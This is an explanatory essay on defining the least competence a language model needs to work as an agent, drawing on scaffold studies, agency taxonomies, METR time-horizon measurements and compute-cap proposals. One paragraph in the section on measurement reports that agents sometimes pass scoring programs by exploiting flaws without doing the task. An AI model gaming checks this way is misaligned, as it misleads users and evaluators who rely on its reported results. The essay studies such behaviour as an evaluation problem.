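# Defining a working AI agent in order to find the least competence it needs

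## What a competence floor is and why it depends on a definition

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Most agents now on sale are built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Some models work well in this role, but others, usually smaller or older, lose track of the task, repeat steps that have already failed or report successes that never happened. The competence floor is the least ability a model needs to work adequately as an agent. Where this floor lies matters to policy because several proposals would limit the computing power used to train AI, to keep models too weak to become dangerous agents.

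A woman wants to move her dental appointment to next week. A base model, meaning the trained language model with nothing added, can write a polite message to the dentist, but it cannot send the message, see her calendar or find out whether the practice replied. A scaffold is the software around the base model that connects it to her email and calendar, keeps a record of earlier steps in a file, and runs a loop that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. When the model outputs "find free slots on Tuesday", the scaffold searches the calendar and returns the result as text. The model then proposes a time, the scaffold sends the message, and the loop continues until the practice confirms. The agent is the base model and the scaffold together.

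*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this loop as planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without it as an agent. It reserves "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory attached to it. The distinction doesn't change where the floor lies, so one word can cover both. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) lists the usual parts of a scaffold as memory, tools, planning modules and the infrastructure on which the agent runs, and says they serve to compensate for the weaknesses of language models and give them ways to act. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines a scaffold as something that calls the model repeatedly and keeps track of the state of the work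 but leaves the model itself unchanged, which is the property that matters most for the floor.

A good scaffold, the software around a model, cannot make every model a working agent. Reid and colleagues call the scaffold "necessary but not sufficient". They credit much of the recent progress to developers who train models on tasks whose results a program can check, which teaches the models to plan over several steps and use tools.

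### Why a limit on tools needs to know where agents begin

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, put it at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 for the leading general models of the time. A compute cap is a legal limit on that number, unlike a threshold that only triggers duties. Aguirre proposes both, with a duty to report above 10^25 FLOP and a cap that starts at 10^27. Tool AI is AI that stays narrow or under human direction and does not pursue goals on its own. In Aguirre's version, people keep the important decisions, and the system does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Some agents qualify if they are narrow and controllable.

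Restricting AI to tools is difficult because a capable base model does not naturally stay a tool. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable intelligence that nobody can easily turn autonomous. The scaffold that makes a model autonomous is ordinary software, which a person with a copy of the model can write or download. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A government that tried to police scaffolds would have to watch everybody who runs a model, whereas large training runs take place in a small number of data centres.

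According to Barnett, a cap works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters to train and the models that developers can train below the cap stay harmless. He counts a model as dangerous if someone could later modify it into a dangerous one, and adding a scaffold is one of the easiest modifications. So whoever drafts the cap needs to know how competent a base model must be before a scaffold can turn it into a working agent. If the cap is far above that point, adding a scaffold to any model just under it would produce a working agent. If the cap is far below that point, it rules out useful tools and adds little safety.

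*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) spells out an inference on which rules of this kind rest. Suppose experience shows that all agents up to 10^24 FLOP are acceptable. A regulator then assumes that agents slightly above, say up to 10^25, are acceptable too, whatever else went into their design. For plain language models, whose performance follows compute fairly regularly, the assumption is reasonable. It is weaker for agents that reason and plan, since much of their performance comes from computing power that they consume while running. A floor in FLOP alone would miss this, which is a reason to define the floor in terms of competence first and translate it into compute afterwards. (The translation itself shifts: Barnett cites estimates that the compute behind a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.)

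Some researchers would remove goal-directedness instead of capping competence. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the available means of acting) together. Its proposed "Scientist AI" leaves out goal-directedness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a related design in which the scaffold runs searches and database lookups under explicit, audited criteria while the model inside only predicts. If such designs work, a safe system could contain a very competent base model. But they reduce the risk only from developers who adopt them, while a cap on competence is meant to cover other developers as well.

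### Four dimensions of agency

A system can be more or less of an agent, in more than one respect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define AI agents as systems that can perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across several domains with limited external control. They compare seven definitions from computer science and identify four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

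Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. At level 0 the system does only what its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates, at level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs human input on critical decisions, and at level 5 it works with no oversight. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by combining how much the system can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. A system with slight direct influence on the physical world therefore gets the same grade, 3, as one with moderate influence through people. Goal complexity runs from one goal the system pursues directly, through goals it must break into many subgoals and balance against each other, to goals it generates for itself. They suggest task length as a rough measure of goal complexity,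 and time horizons apply this idea. Generality runs from a single task, such as one board game, to the whole range of human cognitive work.

They then grade four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
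| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All four systems are old, but the pattern does not depend on their age. The Waymo car ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but below it on generality, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 is two levels more general than AlphaGo but one level less autonomous. AlphaGo played Go better than the best human players, yet it has the lowest grade in three of the four columns. There is no single ranking of these systems from less to more agentic, so anyone who asks which of them is "really" an agent has to say which column counts.

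The grades are a limited guide to the floor. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat their efficacy grades as heuristics. More importantly, a profile describes what kind of action a system takes on but gives little information about how often the action succeeds. Autonomy is partly a setting, since the scaffold may include checkpoints where a human approves the next step, as Reid and colleagues note. The woman with the dental appointment could switch those off, and her agent would become more autonomous without getting any better at booking. A profile also belongs to the whole system, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have hugely different profiles depending on its environment and tools. Finding the competence that a base model needs therefore also requires a test that the whole system either passes or fails.

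### The definition

Let $m$ stand for the competence of a base model and $s$ for a scaffold. Let $T$ be a test, which consists of a population of tasks and a rule for what counts as success, and let $r$ be the reliability level, the success rate that the test demands. The competence floor for $T$ at $r$ is then

$$F(T, r) = \min \{\, m : \text{for some available scaffold } s,\ (m, s) \text{ passes } T \text{ at rate } r \text{ or better} \,\}$$

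In the dental example, $T$ might be moving appointments at practices with online booking, where a move succeeds if both calendars show the new time, and $r$ might be 80%. To find the floor, one runs each model with every available scaffold. The floor is the level of the weakest model that moves at least 80 of 100 appointments with its best scaffold.

The formula simplifies competence to a single number. Reid and colleagues describe language models' abilities as "jagged", strong in some domains and weak in others, so two models with equal general scores may differ a good deal at using a calendar. Any real measurement has to use a stand-in for $m$, such as an index of test scores, and will produce a band of models near the floor instead of a sharp line.

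The word "some" in the formula makes the floor depend on the best scaffold available, not a typical one. A newly published scaffold can therefore lower $F$ or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If it lowers $F$, a model that was below the floor can end up above it without any change to the model.

Sources disagree about how much scaffolds change results in practice. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports the largest gaps, which come from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. On a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 68% of the time with SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% of the time with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at its medium setting fell from 46% to 12%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects published results in which the older GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8%, while Claude Opus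 4 and 4.5 stay between 73.2% and 77.6% across three scaffolds.

In contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three recent models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. The scaffold did affect token use. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per solved task under one scaffold as under another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) likewise reports that the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a substantial effect on running time. These results probably fit with the earlier ones because replacing an unsuitable scaffold with a decent one helps a great deal, while refining a decent one helps little. The small share of variance explained by the model also suggests that the three models were close in strength,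 so the comparison provides little evidence about weak models near the floor, which are the ones the definition concerns.

It is also unsettled whether weak models gain more from a good scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a comparison called Harness-Bench in which weaker models were more sensitive to the scaffold, as the survey's figures for GPT-4o also suggest. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style workflows in several languages, reports contrary evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks under Claude Code, its own developer's scaffold, and 69.8% under OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. A strong model can evidently depend on its fit with a particular scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) addresses the floor directly with a scaffold intended to help models of two and four billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, complete real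 tasks.

Any measured floor is therefore an upper bound on the true floor. Researchers can try only the scaffolds they have, and a model that fails with all of them may pass with one that somebody writes next year. This hardly matters to a firm choosing an agent today, but a legislator whose cap has to hold for a decade must leave room for future scaffolds and further training. *Finding the Right Fit* mentions a method of training a model inside a given scaffold that improved one model by 0.6 points under its own developer's scaffold and by 22.6 points under Codex.

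### What has to be fixed before the floor has a value

The HAL figures also show how the required success rate affects which models qualify. Suppose the only models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the only scaffolds were the two above. At a required rate of 40%, both models qualify. At 50%, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, and at 70% neither does, so there would be no working agent for these tasks. A definition of reliability must also specify what the success rate means. A rate of 80% may mean that the agent always solves four tasks in five and never the fifth, or that it solves every task four times out of five. Reid and colleagues stress consistency over repeated trials, and a user who can learn which tasks to keep from the agent is much better off if it always fails the same ones.

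The population of tasks matters at least as much. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the identity of the task explained 32% of the variance in success, more than ten times the share of model and scaffold together. The same agent's success rate therefore changes with the mix of tasks. If the dental practice takes bookings only by telephone, an agent that handled every online booking may fail every time. Reid and colleagues call software engineering somewhat exceptional, since a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, and agents struggle more in law or long-range planning, where neither is true. A floor measured on code may therefore be too low for legal work.

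Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, add that reports of successful agents often define "success" poorly, and that a test should contain tasks in the same proportions as the work it represents. Their example is the public servant, who spends only a small part of the day on discretionary decisions and much more on administration and coordination. An agent that passes a test of decisions alone may be unable to do the job.

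Even the definition of "agent" can shift the floor. GPT-4o's best result in the survey came with Agentless, a deliberately narrow scaffold that fixes the order of the steps and gives the model little control over what to do next. If an agent must plan, act and observe in a loop, that result arguably does not count, and GPT-4o's score drops towards the 23.2% it reached with SWE-Agent.

Four tests are candidates for $T$. The first measures the longest task the agent can complete, by how long the task would take a skilled person. The second checks whether the agent can do real jobs acceptably, including open-ended ones whose success no program can check. The third checks whether it can reach a result unsupervised, with nobody approving its steps or intervening. The fourth checks whether it can recover from an obstacle that neither the model's training nor its scaffold prepared it for.

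People also want the floor for two purposes. The economic floor is the competence at which agents become worth delegating work to. The loss-of-control floor is the competence at which an agent could start or sustain a situation in which people can no longer stop or correct it, or can do so only by making great sacrifices.

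## Task length as the test

METR, a research nonprofit, gives AI agents tasks that it has also given to skilled people, and grades the agents by how long the tasks took the people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones. A competence floor on this scale would consist of a task length and a success rate, such as "eight hours at 80%".

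### Why hours make a good scale

Most tests of AI report the share of questions a model answers correctly, and that share has no meaning outside the test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each new test, somebody writes a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. If a law set a floor of 60% on one such test, every new model might clear it within a year or two, and legislators would have no way to convert it to a score on the next test.

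The time a task takes people has no upper limit, because harder tasks can take longer. METR's chart therefore covers both GPT-2 (2019) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026), although no single older test could challenge both. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the task lengths in between: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

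The unit, human time, also means something to people who know nothing about AI. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR staff member, calls it the most useful way to make test results intuitive. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) cite the Lexile scale in education as a precedent because it also ties reading ability to something outside the test. They contrast time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can merge many benchmarks into one score because it doesn't tie the score to anything outside AI, so a reader can't tell from an index score what a model can do.

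Time horizons fit the definition of the floor closely. Write $h_r(m)$ for the time horizon of a model of competence $m$ at success rate $r$, with its best available scaffold. The floor for tasks of length $t$ is then

$$F(t, r) = \min \{\, m : h_r(m) \ge t \,\}$$

One set of test runs gives the horizon at several success rates, so the same data can be used to locate several floors. The horizon may also serve as the stand-in for $m$ that any measured floor requires. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a single ability score for each model from its successes and failures on METR's tasks. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). One number per model therefore captures most of the difference between models, at least on these tasks.

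### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced version 1.1 of its task suite (TH1.1) in January 2026. Its 228 tasks come from HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and from a set of very short software tasks. Each consists of written instructions and a program that scores the result. A task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could divide them up. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

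METR then times professionals with about five years of experience on average. Typically about four of them attempt each task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that these testers work in the same computing environment as the agents, with the same instructions, and may search the web but not use AI assistants (RE-Bench's testers could use AI tools). The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one tester needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

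METR tries out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, picks one that suits the model, and then runs the agent six independent times on every task in the main set. Since METR tries only a handful of scaffolds, a floor derived from its horizons is an upper bound on the true floor, as any measured floor is.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates success to task length:

$$\ln \frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

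Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when the chance is 50% and about 1.39 when it is 80%. The parameter $\alpha$ is larger for more able models, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds drop each time the task length doubles. Because HCAST and the other collections contain families of similar tasks, METR gives each task in a large family less weight. The horizon at success rate $r$ is the length at which the curve passes through $r$:

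$$h_r = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln \frac{r}{1-r}\right)/\beta}$$

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon on METR's first suite as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points fix the curve, with $\beta$ at about 0.56 and $\alpha$ at about 4.0. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 has a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

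### The same hour at 50% and at 80%

Suppose a working agent is one that can complete one-hour tasks. If it must succeed 50% of the time, the first model to qualify is either Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, or o3, from April 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, too close to the threshold to be sure it qualifies, and o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes, clearly above it. At an 80% success rate, o3 reached only 20 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 25. The first model past an hour at 80% appears to be Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which METR's chart that month put at 1 hour 3 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore delays the first working agent by 10 to 12 months for tasks of the same length.

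| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

The values for o3 and GPT-5 come from the first suite, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from TH1.1, before a correction in March 2026 lowered its 50% horizon to about 12 hours. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours between suites. Still, a model needed a 50% horizon of 12 to 14 hours to do one-hour tasks four times out of five. Someone who hears "one-hour agent" without asking about the success rate could be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

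By the formula, the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon is $2^{1.39/\beta}$, which depends only on the slope $\beta$, or how steeply success falls with task length. The slope is about 0.63 for o3 and about 0.37 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with a flatter curve succeeds on some very long tasks but fails on more of the short ones than a model with a steeper curve and the same 50% horizon.

It is hard to say whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has really widened. In a discussion of *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the faster growth since 2024, a reader remarks that the two had historically moved in lockstep. The apparent change may come from the fitted curve. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. The curve has only two parameters, so when a model gets better at very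 long tasks, the fit can flatten and the 80% horizon can drop, even if the model has got no worse at short tasks. Jonas Moss, a critic on LessWrong, put the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude. Some statisticians instead give all models a common slope, which predicts success on unseen tasks better but assumes that the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model. With either method, the floor at 80% depends more on the choice of curve than the floor at 50% does.

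### What a success rate consists of

An agent with a 50% success rate may always fail the same half of the tasks or have an even chance on each, and METR reports that GPT-5 falls between the two. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all 26 models, a model's runs at a task all ended the same way in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent and the fitted curves correct. Most of the uncertainty is thus about which tasks an agent can do, and less of it is about how its results vary from run to run.

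A fitted curve alone can't separate these two kinds of uncertainty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about how risk builds up during a task. One agent might make a fatal error at random about once every few hours of work. Another might make no such errors but lack a skill that longer tasks are more likely to require. Both would fail more often as tasks get longer, and their curves could look alike. Repeated runs of the same task can tell them apart, because the first agent will sometimes succeed on another try while the second will keep failing. METR's public data contain enough repeats for this analysis, with more than 41,000 runs on the first suite and 24,000 on TH1.1.

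Present data are not enough to measure horizons at higher success rates. Extending the GPT-5 curve above to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but that estimate would rest on the shape of the curve, not on observed failures. In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of length, more than TH1.1 contains in total. The error rate in the tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

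When asked for figures at higher success rates, METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher rates. This argument is weak because a two-parameter curve ties the two trends together and the gap between the published values has grown. Even if the trend were the same, it wouldn't show how much higher the floor is at 99% than at 50%. The difference could be one year of progress or several, and nobody can currently say which. This uncertainty is serious because some work is only worth delegating at success rates of 98% or more.

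### Where measurement stands

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged TH1.1 as nearly saturated. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a larger factor than time horizons typically grow by in a year. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

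METR's length estimates are also least reliable for the longest tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that METR put at eight hours or more. This uncertainty makes small analytical choices matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a technique that limits how closely a fit can follow the data. Fixing the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

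The measured horizon can also depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people review the flagged runs and re-score them where necessary. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not regard them as robust. Such a spread can arise because a flat curve makes the horizon sensitive to changes in the success rate. With a slope as flat as that of Claude Opus 4.6, counting enough runs as failures to lower the success rate at the horizon from 50% to 45%, with a matching shift elsewhere, cuts the horizon by about a third.

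Whether a cheating run should count as a failure depends on what the minimum competence level will be used for. A customer who wants working software has no use for an agent that fakes a passing test, so for the customer the run is a failure. The answer is less clear for a regulator worried about dangerous agents, since finding an unintended way past a check also takes some competence.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a large update with a second task suite (TH2). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended tasks, on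 which models are weaker. On tasks that a program can check, growth remained exponential. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from the news site The Information showing that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These second-hand figures fit with earlier ones. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, the rate that *METR time horizons now 10x year* found for the period since 2024, up from about threefold before. The post predicted that the pace would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, which had evidently not happened by November 2026. The increase from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra seven months later is a doubling every four months, though the two figures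 come from different suites. Over the whole period since 2019 the pace was much slower, with a doubling every 196 days in the January 2026 release.

In January 2026, Kwa stood by a forecast that horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030. He based it on the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. At the faster pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would go from 40 hours in September 2026 to 167 hours in the first half of 2027. The best models may therefore come within reach of any minimum horizon that a law sets before the law takes effect, even if that minimum looks remote at the time of drafting.

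### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve $f$, common to all models, that can bend but never turn downwards:

$$\ln \frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

They then estimated $f$ from the 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. To check that the flat stretch wasn't an accident of fitting, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted success on each group from the other four. The flexible curves beat METR's approach on all 12 accuracy measures, although for most individual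 models the difference was too small to be certain.

The 50% horizon is the task length $t$ at which $f(\log_2 t)$ equals $\alpha/\beta$. A small gain in ability $\alpha$ lengthens the horizon a little where $f$ rises steeply, but much more where $f$ is nearly flat, because there much longer tasks are barely harder. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

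If a regulator sets the floor at 5 minutes and a colleague proposes a stricter 25, the required task length is five times as long, but nearly the same models pass. A model's ability estimate also always has some error, and in the flat stretch a slight error can turn a 3-minute model into a 20-minute one. A floor stated in minutes is therefore close to arbitrary in this range, because changing the required length barely changes the competence required. A regulator who needs a floor there would do better to state it as an ability score, which Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting whenever there are doubts about what the horizons measure.

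The models most affected date from the GPT-4 era, with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, but the 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5, at 20 and 25 minutes, also lie within the flat stretch. Minutes measure difficulty worst in this range, which is where someone would naturally look to find when agents became able to do short tasks reliably and so started to be useful.

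METR had anticipated part of this. In his note, Kwa agrees that a flexible curve of this kind would be better, but says METR didn't use one because it wanted a method that people could easily understand, had too few tasks to fit more parameters, and repeats the fit about 300,000 times in its analysis. When METR tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, the curves predicted no better than the simple version. Nguyen and Fithian attribute this to fitting the curves separately, and they get around the shortage of data by having all 26 models share one curve.

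They don't dispute the exponential growth. The fit doesn't use release dates, and the trend appears only when someone plots the horizons against them. They are concerned about longer tasks, because difficulty may not rise evenly with length beyond the 30 hours or so that TH1.1 covers. If difficulty is flat again between, say, one and three weeks, models will seem to leap across that range, and a cap aimed at two weeks will have the same defect as a floor at 10 minutes.

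### How long a human hour is

The scale also depends on how long tasks take humans. METR treats the length of each task as known exactly, though it usually rests on a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%.

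The largest effect came from a systematic error. If METR's testers, as a group, were faster or slower than the professionals they represent by about as much as individuals differ from each other on the same task, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. This is a scenario, not an estimate of the actual error, but it is hard to rule out with so few testers per task. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress.

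The estimated task lengths have known biases in both directions. Kwa left out failed attempts because testers often failed for irrelevant reasons, and he accepts that including them would make the estimates longer. Using top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would make the estimates shorter because they would be faster than METR's testers. METR also says that its times are probably longer than those of a professional who does equivalent work every day and knows the surroundings, so it recommends reading "two hours" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa estimates that the effect of different reasonable conventions is more than a factor of 1.25.

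Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further. He argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers, so we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers. Kwa answers the second charge by arguing that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even a sizeable error makes little difference to the growth rate, and that METR applied its conventions consistently. This is a good defence of the slope, because if every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon on the chart would shift by that factor and the slope would stay the same.

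A fixed error in the human times can still change whether a given model appears able to do one-hour tasks, which matters more for setting a floor than how fast horizons grow. An error that varies with task length would also change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger testers to harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa passes on a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR may have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

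### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by the human labour an agent can replace. Kwa first corrects the most common misreading, that it measures how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in two hours. An agent that works all night may have a horizon of a few minutes if it only repeats small steps.

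A horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't apply to other kinds. Kwa reports that horizons on visual computer use, where the agent operates a screen by sight, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Even within software, OpenAI tested models on a set of freelance jobs and found that a job's price, which should rise with the hours it takes, had no relation to whether models succeeded. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

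Witkin's complaint about contrived tasks draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Programs score the results, so the tasks can't leave much open to judgement. The agents don't have to cooperate or compete with others, limited resources seldom matter, and few tasks penalise a single mistake. METR rates each task on 16 features that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than 8. METR also found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Witkin and METR disagree mainly about what these differences imply. Witkin thinks almost nothing of substance can be learned from the results, while Kwa still considers them good evidence about the rate of progress on software and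 research tasks.

The gap between METR's tasks and real work matters more as horizons lengthen, because people rarely work for months without talking to anyone. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean for an AI. It might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or to do the whole project without any feedback. METR's tasks at the time involved no back-and-forth with a human, so Kwa writes that "there is no right answer".

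## Success on real and open-ended work as the test

An alternative to timing agents on tidy tasks is to ask whether they succeed at real, open-ended work. For example, a researcher at an AI company might ask an agent to find out why this week's training run is slower than last week's. The cause could be a faulty chip, a colleague's change to the data-loading code, or a mistake in measuring the speed, in which case the run may not be slower at all. No program can score the answer, and the agent has succeeded only if the researcher can act on what it found.

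### Why benchmarks may flatter agents

Lee describes how tasks in real workplaces differ from benchmark tasks. Workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and require dealing with other people or the outside world. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, and the goal can change during the work. People may also disagree about whether the finished work is any good. Lee expects these complications to matter more for tasks that take weeks or months, and thinks the abilities researchers can measure may increasingly differ from the abilities people care about.

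Benchmarks may be a poor guide to progress on open-ended work, because the way developers train models may improve agents faster on tasks that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and maths, where a program can confirm success at once. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where the method is harder to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

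Training and benchmarks therefore favour the same sort of task, and a competence floor measured on benchmarks is probably too low for the rest of people's work. To avoid this, one can build the test $T$ from tasks people want done, and count a task as a success if the person who wanted the result can use it. Evidence of this kind is scarce, and most of it concerns AI research, because AI companies use agents heavily and have begun to publish how well the agents do.

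### OpenAI's record of its own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both the hours and the success rates are estimates. METR times people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person. Real tasks seldom come with a scoring program, so the agent's success has to be judged, and the judgment may be too generous. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

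The success rate also depends on whether an agent may have help. In OpenAI's first set of figures, published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The November report describes tasks that agents complete on their own, and OpenAI had updated its method since September, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

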